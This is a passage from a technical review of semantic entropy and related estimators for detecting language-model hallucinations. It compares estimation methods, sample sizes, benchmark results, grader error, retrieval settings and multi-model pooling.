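| 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.42 |
| ten clusters of 1 | 0.0 | 2.30 | undefined |

The Chao–Shen estimate is undefined when all ten answers differ in meaning, which is when the model looks most uncertain. It also relies heavily on single-answer clusters, so it magnifies the entailment judge's mistakes. If all ten answers mean the same thing but the judge puts one in its own cluster, the true entropy of the sample is 0, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53.

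### The hybrid estimator

Good–Turing fails on some samples, so McCabe and colleagues add a second estimate of the number of meanings, using Lin and colleagues' method of computing it from the eigenvalues of a graph of entailment probabilities. The hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the eigenvalue-based one if every answer is in its own cluster. It then divides the number of observed clusters by the chosen estimate and uses the result as C in the Chao–Shen formula.

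In the Australian example, an eigenvalue-based estimate of five or less would leave the entropy at 1.42. An estimate of six would lower C to 0.67 and raise the entropy to 1.45. For ten different answers and an eigenvalue-based estimate of ten, the hybrid gives 3.54 nats, above the plug-in maximum of 2.30.

McCabe and colleagues tested accuracy by comparing estimates from ten answers with the likelihood-based entropy of 100 answers. They used five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, four of which appear below.

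| Model and questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, general knowledge (HotpotQA) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge (SQuAD 2.0) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3.5-3.8B, questions with several correct answers | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, biomedical (BioASQ) | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

For Mistral on BioASQ, the square roots of these figures give a typical error of 1.43 for the plug-in estimate and 0.85 for the hybrid, which is still large. The reference is also imperfect, since 100 samples can miss meanings. However, well before the hundredth answer, each batch of ten added little new information.

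The hybrid estimate can also overestimate entropy. On three questions, Gemma-3-12B gave one answer almost every time, but a very rare alternative appeared among the first ten samples, and the hybrid estimate was at least ten times the reference value. A meaning with a probability of 0.01 appears in about one in ten sets of ten samples, and when it does, the correction raises the estimate to account for meanings not yet seen. String probabilities help here because they show that the rare answer is improbable.

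A newer estimator, from McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, calculates the missing probability m in a different way. It assumes that v unseen meanings share m equally and that the observed shares shrink by a factor of 1 − m. A distribution of that form implies a certain expected missing probability after n draws, and the software looks for the m that equals its own implied value:

m = (1 − m) Σ p̂ᵢ (1 − (1 − m)p̂ᵢ)ⁿ + m(1 − m/v)ⁿ

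For clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 answers, plus one unseen meaning, the solution is m = 0.13. Using 1 − m as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula gives 1.41 nats. McCabe and Huang tested the method on ten draws from each of 72 artificial distributions. It had the lowest average error for all eight types of distribution when there were more categories than draws.

### A Bayesian estimate

The estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* assigns a plausibility to every possible set of meaning probabilities, then averages the entropy over all of them. If there are K possible meanings and cⱼ answers with meaning j, the belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with the parameters

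α + c₁, α + c₂, …, α + c_K

The prior parameter α works like α imaginary answers added to every meaning before sampling starts. With five possible meanings and α = 1, the Australian example has parameters 7, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The unseen fifth meaning therefore gets an average probability of 1/15 instead of 0. When the parameters are whole numbers aⱼ that add up to A, the average entropy is

E = h(A) − Σ (aⱼ/A) h(aⱼ)

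where h is the same sum of fractions as in the Zipf calculation. Here it gives 3.32 − 2.04 = 1.27 nats, between the plug-in and Chao–Shen values.

The string probabilities then set lower bounds on the meaning probabilities, and the method narrows the belief by discarding every set of meaning probabilities that breaks them. In the example, the average probability of Canberra is 7/15, or about 0.47. If the single string "Canberra" had a probability of 0.65, the method would rule out any lower probability for that meaning, and the average entropy would fall. The restricted average has no simple formula, so the software draws random sets of probabilities that satisfy the bounds and averages their entropies, weighted by plausibility. In the experiments, this took about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor, while generating the answers took over a week on a GPU.

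In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown. The method uses 200 training questions to estimate how often each number occurs. This requires grouping their answers by meaning, but the answers don't have to be graded. For a new question, the method excludes any number smaller than the count of meanings already observed, then averages the entropy estimates for the remaining numbers, weighted by how likely each number is. With α = 1 and no string bounds, the Australian example gives 1.13 nats for four possible meanings, 1.27 for five and 1.40 for six. If the chances of these numbers were 50%, 30% and 20%, the final estimate would be 1.23 nats.

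The string bounds make even one answer informative. The plug-in entropy of a single answer is always 0, but the answer's probability can vary widely. If the string has a probability of 0.95, other meanings have a total probability of at most 0.05, and with five possible meanings the entropy can't exceed 0.27 nats. A probability of 0.05 allows almost any entropy, so the estimate stays high.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* tested this on three models and four question sets. The results below are AUROCs averaged over the twelve combinations.

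| Answers per question | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The advantage shrinks quickly with more samples. Simpler measures can also match or outperform the one-answer version. For Mistral-Small-24B, the probability of a low-temperature answer did better on three of the four question sets. One-answer estimates should be even weaker for full sentences, because the string bounds are usually too low to help.

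### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The Bayesian belief also has a variance, which measures how much the plausible entropies differ. A system can therefore sample one answer at a time and stop once the variance falls to a threshold γ or below. The inequality printed in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* is reversed and would stop sampling while the estimate was still poor. The paper's remark that a larger γ allows fewer samples is correct for the rule given here.

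With adaptive stopping, the Bayesian method needed 59% as many samples as the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC, on average across datasets. The abstract of the journal version of *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* gives 53%. These are averages, so a hard question can still need many more samples than a fixed budget would allow. Sampling one answer at a time also takes longer than generating ten at once, even if it uses less computation.

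Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the method in *Efficient Hallucination Detection* by estimating the likely number of meanings separately for each question. They base the estimate on the model's uncertainty about the words that matter most to the first answer's meaning. They update it as more answers arrive, whereas the earlier method only rules out numbers that are too small. They generate these further answers with steered sampling similar to SDLG.

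With an average of two samples per question, AUROC was 0.09 higher than for semantic entropy with SDLG, averaged over three models and four question sets. With five samples, it was 0.05 higher. Tests with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA measured the contribution of each part separately.

| Version | AUROC, average of 2 samples | AUROC, average of 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic entropy, fixed number of samples | 0.759 | 0.866 |
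| Bayesian estimate, fixed number of samples | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Full method without steering | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| Full method without the question-specific prior | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |

Adaptive stopping contributed somewhat more than the Bayesian estimate. It also took more samples for the questions that needed them. Many CoQA questions needed only one or two samples, while most questions in SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, used close to the maximum.

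The way Sun and colleagues graded answers probably makes these AUROCs higher than they would be in use. They sampled three answers per question and counted the question as a hallucination if any of the three was wrong. A question is more likely to be counted as a hallucination when the model's answers vary, even if the answer a user would normally see is right. The label therefore partly measures the same variation as semantic entropy. This affects every sampling method in the comparison, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the AUROCs themselves.

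A system that only has to decide whether to flag an answer could use fewer samples by stopping once the plausible entropies all lie on one side of the cut-off, instead of waiting for the variance to fall below a threshold. If the cut-off is 1.0 nats and the entropy is almost certainly between 1.6 and 2.4, more samples would improve the estimate without changing the decision.

### Does a more accurate entropy detect more errors?

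More accurate entropy estimates don't necessarily give a higher AUROC, which depends only on the ranking of the questions. Raising every estimate by 30% might bring the estimates much closer to the true entropies, but it would leave the ranking unchanged.

Estimators based only on counts can do little to change the ranking. Ten answers can form only 42 patterns of cluster sizes, and five answers only seven. Each estimator assigns one value to each pattern, so two estimators produce different rankings only if they order the patterns differently. The table of Chao–Shen values contains one such difference. The plug-in estimate is slightly higher for 5, 5 than for 8, 1, 1, while the Chao–Shen estimate is much higher for 8, 1, 1. Which order detects errors better depends on whether wrong answers more often come with an even split or with a few stray alternatives, and this can't be determined from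 how accurately each estimator measures entropy.

McCabe and Huang found that corrected entropy estimators with very different accuracy were almost equally good at detecting wrong answers. In their simulations with more categories than draws and all categories equally likely, SENECA had a typical error of 0.49, compared with 1.35 for the James–Stein estimator, which pulls observed shares towards equality. They then used both, along with three other corrected estimators, to detect wrong answers from five language models on six question sets. All five estimators had a higher overall AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy, but they differed from one another by at most about 0.00055.

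McCabe and colleagues found a similar result in their earlier comparison. They ranked eleven methods by how often each had the higher AUROC in pairwise comparisons and computed a 95% interval for each rank.

| Method | Rank interval |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalue-based number of meanings | 1 to 3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1 to 3 |
| Hybrid number of meanings | 1 to 4 |
| Predictive entropy (over strings) | 3 to 4 |
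| Hybrid entropy | 4 to 5 |
| Plug-in, Chao–Shen and likelihood-based semantic entropy | 7 to 11 |

Chao–Shen reduced the estimation error in every combination of model and question set, but in detection it ended up in the same group as the plug-in estimate. The hybrid entropy did better, and so did the hybrid's estimate of the number of meanings, which isn't an entropy. Both use entailment probabilities, which contain information that cluster sizes leave out. For example, two answers that the judge narrowly fails to match are more alike than two that contradict each other, but clustering counts both pairs as different. The Bayesian estimator also gets extra information, from string probabilities. Better detection therefore seems to come mostly from using more information about the same answers, and only slightly from correcting the bias.

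Predictive entropy's high rank seems to conflict with the original argument that uncertainty should be measured over meanings. The ranking may be specific to these models and question sets, since other studies have found that semantic entropy works better. Still, it suggests that grouping ten answers into crude clusters can lose enough information to cancel out the advantage of ignoring wording.

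An accurate value matters more when a system compares entropies based on different numbers of samples. For the same question, the plug-in estimate is lower on average with five sampled answers than with 20, so a single cut-off would treat the two cases unequally. Adaptive sampling has the same problem if it uses plug-in estimates.

### How many samples are enough

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that sampling methods typically use 5 to 20 answers. For ranking short answers, most of the benefit comes from the first five. With Llama-2 on Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy rose from 0.65 with two answers to 0.73 with five, but only to 0.74 with seven. The Bayesian estimate reached 0.75 with four answers.

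Ruling out a serious alternative takes more samples. The table shows the total probability at which all other meanings together would still have a 5% chance of never appearing in the samples.

| Identical answers in a row | Combined probability of other meanings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Five identical answers are weak evidence that the model would nearly always say the same thing. Chao–Shen and SENECA don't reflect this, as both estimate an entropy of 0 for any number of identical answers. With α = 1 and two possible meanings, the Bayesian estimate without string bounds is still 0.25 nats after ten identical answers.

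Estimating entropy can take dozens of samples when many meanings are possible. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model wrote formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do, for 161 programming tasks. The average entropy of these specifications rose from 1.00 nats with five samples to 1.97 with 30 and 2.20 with 50, so it had not leveled off at the largest sample size. The study used 30 samples as a compromise between coverage and cost.

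Rare meanings also make a weak judge more harmful, as Yu and Liu (2026) prove in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*. If the number of possible meanings is fixed and every answer's meaning is known exactly, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. For a judge that is barely better than chance, they replace n with an effective sample size

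N = nᴷ Δ²ᴷ⁻²

where K is the maximum number of meanings and Δ is how much more often the judge reports a match for answers that mean the same than for answers that don't. If no meaning is rare, the squared error shrinks like 1/N. If s meanings can be rare, with s at least two, it shrinks only like 1/N^(1/s) in the worst case. Halving it then takes 16 times the effective sample size when four meanings can be rare, instead of twice. The theory covers judges for which nΔ² is close to 0. With ten answers and a Δ of 0.8, nΔ² is 6.4, so the exact rates don't describe a reasonably good judge.

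An operator can choose how many answers to sample per question by generating a large batch once, as *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* did with 100 answers per question. Repeatedly drawing subsets of five, ten or 20 from the stored answers shows how often a question's entropy estimate would cross the cut-off by chance at each sample size. The operator doesn't need to know the correct answers and can repeat the test for each type of question the system receives.

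## The 2024 Nature experiments and what later tests found

The question-answering experiment in *Nature* tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues used six open models: LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five datasets:

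- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions
- SQuAD 1.1, questions about Wikipedia passages
- BioASQ, life-science questions from the 2023 round of an annual challenge
- NQ-Open, questions that people had typed into Google
- SVAMP, arithmetic word problems at elementary-school level

The researchers withheld any passage that a dataset supplied containing the answer, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the passages. The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, and the answers averaged 96 characters. For each question, the researchers calculated the entropy from ten sampled answers and used GPT-4 to grade a separate answer generated at low temperature. GPT-4 judged whether that answer meant the same as the dataset's reference answer, and Farquhar and colleagues checked its grades against human judgement.

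### Baselines and results

They compared semantic entropy with three other scores. Naive entropy uses the length-normalised probabilities of the sampled strings and ignores their meaning.

The second baseline is a version of P(True), the model's assessment of its own answer. The prompt contains up to 20 worked examples with known outcomes, then all the sampled answers, and finally the question of whether the most probable one is true.

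The third baseline, embedding regression, is a logistic regression classifier. It takes the model's final hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers, and predicts whether the answer will be right. It is trained on 400 questions with graded answers per dataset.

| Method | Graded examples needed | Mean AUROC, 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | none | 0.790 |
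| P(True) | up to 20 in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | none | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 400 for training | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Farquhar and colleagues give no standard errors for the averages, but the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. A single AUROC near 0.79 on 400 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.02, and these figures average 30 of them.

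The classifier's AUROC was even lower when Farquhar and colleagues trained it on one of the other four datasets instead of the one under test. A classifier can learn cues that predict errors in one kind of question but not in another. Semantic entropy doesn't need this training, although its cut-off may still need adjusting for new questions.

The comparison probably understates what classifiers can do. Four hundred examples are few for a classifier whose input is a vector of several thousand numbers, and Datta and colleagues later found that classifiers trained on internal states beat semantic entropy in all five languages they tested. P(True) also improved with model size in the *Nature* study, which fits Seifi and colleagues' finding that it matched sampling in models of 26 billion parameters or more.

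### From predicting errors to detecting confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, but the AUROC measures how well the score predicts wrong answers of any kind. They argue that the results are a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers include consistent errors, which it can't detect.

The arithmetic supports them. If w is the share of wrong answers that are confabulations, then

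AUROC(all errors) = w × AUROC(confabulations) + (1 − w) × AUROC(other errors)

If 80% of the errors were confabulations and the method's AUROC on the rest were 0.45, an overall AUROC of 0.79 would mean an AUROC of 0.875 on confabulations. The AUROC on confabulations is at least as high as the overall AUROC whenever the method does no better on other errors than on confabulations. Tan and colleagues' much lower AUROCs for self-consistent errors suggest that this condition holds.

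However, part of this success follows from the definition of confabulations as arbitrary, since semantic entropy measures arbitrariness and can hardly fail to give them high scores. The experiment also provides evidence that many of these models' errors were arbitrary and that most of their correct answers were not. Even a perfect measure of arbitrariness would have an AUROC below 1, because a model that alternates between two answers is sometimes right by chance.

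Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because embedding regression can learn to spot other kinds of error and still did worse than semantic entropy. This is weak evidence, since embedding regression may have done worse simply because it had little training data. The share of confabulations also depends on the test. The researchers withheld the passages to induce confabulations, so semantic entropy could score below 0.790 on a system that supplies passages, or on newer models whose answers vary less.

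### Reception

*Nature* published a commentary by Karin Verspoor alongside the study. The University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, overstates the comparison by describing semantic entropy as much better than all previous methods. The study tested it against the three baselines above. The press release also lists GPT-4 among six open-source models, but GPT-4 is closed and was tested only in the separate biography experiment.

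In the same release, Farquhar warns, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He adds that failures are most dangerous when a system is confident and systematic. According to the release, the extra computation is worthwhile where accuracy is paramount.

Among independent tests in medicine, Jones's AUROC on examination questions came close to the *Nature* average.

### Newer models: arithmetic, trivia and code

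Semantic entropy has done well on mathematics with a small 2025 model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* tested Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on 250 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871, with a 95% interval of 0.820 to 0.915, and a second set of 150 problems gave 0.863. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.647. In a further run that varied the number of sampled answers, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.79 with three, 0.87 with five and 0.86 with ten.

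The same paper shows how a good AUROC can mislead. On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy, using ten samples and an NLI model, scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question scored 0.839 and 0.830, so semantic entropy gave no measurable improvement over it.

The GSM8K result passed this check. The measure of difficulty was the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. This count reached only 0.649, even though it uses information a deployed system wouldn't have. But in predicting whether a 12-billion-parameter model would fail on the same problem, the small model's semantic entropy scored 0.639 and the step count 0.633. Semantic entropy carries information about the model that produced the samples, but little about another model beyond how hard the question is.

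*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reported a less favourable result after testing four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with five samples per question. Across all 600 answers, semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Asking the model to rate its own claims worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688. Cherif suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions when wrong and vary their framing when right.

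This pooled result is hard to interpret because the error rate was 93% on one of the three datasets and about 2.5% on another. An AUROC over such a mixture largely measures how well a score separates the datasets. The reversal also wasn't universal. Cherif flipped the sign of the score for every model, and for Qwen2.5-3B on TruthfulQA the flipped score had an AUROC of 0.307, so the original had 0.693.

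For much larger models, the best evidence comes from programming. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) sampled 12 programs for each of a set of LiveCodeBench contest problems. They clustered programs that gave the same outputs on the same test inputs. They measured the correlation between discrete semantic entropy and the average share of hidden tests that the programs passed. A correlation of −1 would mean that correctness falls in exact proportion as entropy rises.

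Across seven models of 8 to 485 billion parameters, the correlation for semantic entropy was between −0.60 and −0.74, and it was not clearly weaker for the largest models. The correlation for predictive entropy ranged from −0.43 to +0.27, so for some models higher predictive entropy went with better programs. Grouping by meaning therefore still matters a great deal for code, where programs that behave the same way can be written in many ways.

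How the programs are grouped matters as much. Wei and colleagues set a cut-off that let through 5% of the failing programs, then measured the share of passing programs it let through. For three models, that share was 18% to 41% when programs were grouped by behaviour. Grouping with an NLI model let through about 5%, the same as a random score would.

### When the system supplies a passage

Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The *Nature* study deliberately excluded this setup. Semantic entropy may miss errors there, because a model given a passage tends to take its answer from it. If the passage names the wrong stadium for a football club, all ten samples may repeat that name, which would make the entropy zero.

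*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested semantic entropy and other measures with retrievers of different quality, including one that always returned irrelevant documents and one that always ranked the right document first. The measures behaved inconsistently and mostly got worse when the prompt contained documents.

To explain this, they set out five conditions that a sensible score should meet. For example, uncertainty should fall if a document supports the answer the model already gave, rise if the document contradicts that answer but the model sticks to it, and stay about the same if the document is irrelevant and the answer doesn't change. Existing measures met only two of the five conditions and violated the other three in most cases. Adjusting the scores according to how the document related to the answer improved their AUROC.

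The size of the problem for semantic entropy is uncertain because Soudani and colleagues define semantic entropy with the flawed 2023 formula. The difficulty with copied answers would remain with any estimator.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison of 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks. Every family of scores did better than guessing on short factual questions without passages, but most were close to guessing on the RAGTruth task, for which human annotators marked any part of a response that the supplied text contradicted or didn't support.

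With Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, response length predicted hallucination better than any uncertainty score, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69 for the best score. The hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest fifth. The seven scores with the highest average AUROC across all four tasks included the probability of the whole response but not semantic entropy.

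These results come from LLaMA 2-generation models, because the RAGTruth annotations exist only for older models. The RAGTruth responses were also long, averaging 194 tokens, which makes whole answers hard to compare for reasons unrelated to the passages. RAGTruth also defines error differently from the *Nature* experiments, counting a true statement as a hallucination if the passage doesn't support it. A model that consistently adds a correct fact from memory is therefore marked wrong even though its entropy is zero.

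The choice of task affected the ranking of the 46 scores more than the choice of model did. Agnimo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Agreement was about 0.1 between different tasks with the same model, and 0.30 to 0.71 between different models on the same task. A good result on trivia questions is therefore poor evidence that a score will work on document summaries.

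### When the grader makes mistakes

An AUROC is only as reliable as the correctness labels used to calculate it. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that graded answers automatically, only 14 checked the grader against human judgments, as the *Nature* study did.

Random grading errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers graded wrong that are really right, and b the share graded right that are really wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, then

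measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

When a and b are both 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.92 becomes 0.84 and a true AUROC of 0.76 becomes 0.71. The higher AUROC falls more but remains the higher of the two.

Real graders do more damage than that. Ilia and Aziz graded by hand the answers of four Llama and Qwen models to 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, then compared seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic grading. The table shows two of the scores for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Grader quality is the grader's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the grader marks most right answers, and few wrong ones, as right.

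| Grader | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Good automatic graders (F1 above 0.7) | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Medium graders (0.3 to 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Bad graders (below 0.3) | 0.73 | 0.78 |

With medium or bad graders, semantic entropy appears to be the better score, but with human grading it is far behind. The bad graders included exact matching against the reference answer. Random grading errors couldn't reverse the order, so the graders' mistakes must be related to the model's confidence. For instance, a grader that looks for matching words may reject correct answers with unusual phrasing, and the model may be very sure of those answers.

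The human grades also allow one of the fairest comparisons of semantic entropy with methods that need less computation. Semantic entropy was neither the best nor the worst of the seven scores in any of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Predictive entropy came last in nine. Grouping by meaning thus improved on string entropy, as the Oxford group had argued and contrary to McCabe and colleagues' ranking. The best score varied by combination, and included the probability of the answer, P(True) and stated confidence. Each combination had only 100 questions, so small differences in these rankings may be due to chance.

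### Errors that every sample repeats

When every sampled answer repeats the same mistake, semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. Any cut-off that flags this answer would also flag every answer the model consistently gets right. Drawing more samples doesn't help if they repeat the mistake, and neither does a better entailment judge or entropy estimator.

A model can also create such consistency as it writes, because later text builds on a false claim once the model has made it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined false claims in long answers from Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, semantic entropy averaged 0.26 to 0.37 nats on the first false claim in a run and 0.17 to 0.26 nats on the false claims that directly followed, a drop of 28% to 34%. There were almost four times as many of these follow-on claims as first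 ones.

Chakrabarti calls this blindness, which is somewhat too strong, since the scores fell by about a third rather than to zero. Working out how many of the later claims escape detection would also require the scores of true claims at the same points in the text.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject the whole approach because of consistent errors. They argue that semantic entropy and most related measures are just unsupervised clustering, which sorts a model's outputs into groups without any information about which group is true, so a tight cluster shows only that the outputs agree.

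They consider the objection that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, so a low score for a confident error is correct and the fault lies with the model. They answer that a score used for safety has to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever it was meant to describe. They also respond to the objection that agreement predicts correctness well enough in practice, arguing that a high AUROC mostly reflects easy cases. They want researchers to report how many errors a method catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers.

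They also report that different measures flag different questions. When semantic entropy and P(True) each flagged the most uncertain 10% of questions for Qwen2.5-32B, about 15% of the questions flagged by one were also flagged by the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Calling semantic entropy "clustering" is accurate but adds nothing new, since clustering is the second of its three steps. The criticism that it can't detect consistent errors repeats a limit that Farquhar and colleagues state themselves. Chen and colleagues go too far when they call the field's evaluation internal, because an AUROC compares the scores with outside labels of correctness, as they acknowledge elsewhere. The low overlap doesn't show that either measure is useless, because two measures can catch different errors. Chen and colleagues' most useful point is their demand for results at very low false-alarm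 rates, because a detector can score well on average across all cut-offs and still miss nearly every confident error.

### Pooling answers from several models

If one model always makes the same mistake, a different model may make another. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which a program must go backwards through a list and count the steps needed to collect all the numbers from 1 to k. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that looked different but all made the mistake of counting only the steps that landed on numbers between 1 and k. The three behaved identically, so their semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B instead went through the list in the wrong direction. Combining both models' programs revealed the disagreement.

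Wei and colleagues give each model equal weight, average the cluster probabilities and take the entropy of the result. This entropy has two parts:

entropy of the pool = average entropy within each model + disagreement between the models

The second part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the models have the same distribution over meanings. If the two models' programs in the example form two separate clusters, one per model, the first part is 0 and the second is ln 2, so the pool has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The score correctly indicates a problem, though neither model has written a correct program.

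Such shared mistakes were common. On easy problems where at least three of six programs were wrong, five or more of the six behaved identically in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three of the six programs came from each model, this happened in 6% of cases. Some of that drop is automatic, because any five matching programs must now include some from both models.

The next table compares the correlation with correctness for single models and pairs, with 12 programs in every case. More negative is better.

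| Pair | First model alone | Second model alone | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.60 | −0.67 | −0.71 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | −0.69 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-8B | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | −0.67 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B and gpt-oss-120B | −0.63 | −0.67 | −0.66 |

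Wei and colleagues compare each pool with the first model in the pair. The gain from pooling Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B looks large by this measure, but GLM4-9B alone did as well as the pair. Pooling clearly improved on the better model only for gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B. It helped a little for two pairs within the Qwen3 family and made almost no difference for the rest.

Pooling looked better in the test with a cut-off. With the cut-off set to let through 5% of failing programs, the share of passing programs accepted rose from 40% to 72% for Qwen3-8B, from 18% to 49% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 41% to 60% for gpt-oss-20B. The pooled system also chose its program from both models' output, so these figures reflect both a better warning signal and a different set of programs.

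The evidence is thinner for ordinary questions. *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the average semantic entropy of several models to their average divergence from the pooled distribution. With equal weights, this sum is the same quantity that Wei and colleagues use. On 200 TriviaQA questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.772, versus an average of 0.687 for single-model semantic entropy. With two models, AUROC rose only from 0.670 to 0.683. AURAC didn't improve in either case, so pooling would not have helped a system that refused the most uncertain questions.

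Disagreement between pooled models can also be misleading. If a strong model always answers a question correctly and a weaker one always gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is again 0.69 nats, and the system may reject a good answer. Models trained on similar text can also share a misconception, and then the pooled entropy stays at zero.

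## Graph measures of how far answers disagree

Hard clustering counts any two answers as either the same or different. Lin and colleagues instead represent the sampled answers to a question as nodes in a graph and weight the link between each pair from 0 to 1 by how similar the two answers are. Their measures need only the answers' text, so they work with black-box models.

They give two reasons for the change. First, similarity in meaning is often a matter of degree. When asked which city had Zeus as its patron god, a model might answer "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another, which are related but not equivalent. Second, hard clusters can depend on the order of the answers, because an NLI model's judgements may not be transitive. A graph uses every pair of answers, so their order has no effect.

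Twenty different answers need 380 entailment calls, which took Lin and colleagues about 0.8 seconds per question with a small NLI model. Generating the answers took 2 to 11 seconds.

### Weighting the links

Lin and colleagues tried three measures of similarity:

- the probability that one answer entails the other
- 1 minus the probability that one contradicts the other
- Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of different words in both together

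Jaccard similarity needs no NLI model, but it doesn't recognize paraphrases. "On foot" and "walking" share no words, so their similarity is 0. The two NLI probabilities can differ by direction, so Lin and colleagues average the two directions to get a single weight wᵢⱼ. The weights form a similarity matrix W, with 1s on the diagonal because every answer is identical to itself.

### A continuous count of meanings

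The simplest black-box measure is the number of hard clusters, which Kuhn and colleagues had already tested. Lin and colleagues' eigenvalue sum is a continuous version of it. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up each row of W to get the answer's degree dᵢ, its total similarity to all the answers, including itself.
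2. Divide each weight wᵢⱼ by √(dᵢdⱼ), and subtract the resulting matrix from the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. This gives the normalised Laplacian L.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of L and compute

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

To see why this counts meanings, suppose that all weights are 0 or 1. For any list of numbers f, with one number per answer,

fᵀLf = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ)²

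An eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 makes the left side 0, so every term on the right must be 0. Then fᵢ/√dᵢ must be the same for any two linked answers, but it can differ between groups that have no links to each other. L therefore has one eigenvalue of 0 for each separate group, and each of these eigenvalues adds 1 to the sum.

The other eigenvalues add nothing if all the answers in a group match one another. In a group of n such answers, every degree is n, so step 2 turns each weight into 1/n. L then has one eigenvalue of 0 and n − 1 eigenvalues of 1 for that group, so the group adds exactly 1 to the sum, whatever its size.

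If matching isn't transitive, the sum can exceed the number of separate groups even when all weights are 0 or 1. For example, "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" may each match "1998" but not each other. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.5 and 1.17, so the sum is 1.5, even though the three answers form a single connected component.

With intermediate weights, the sum usually falls between whole numbers. Suppose a model answers "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Sydney". The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third.

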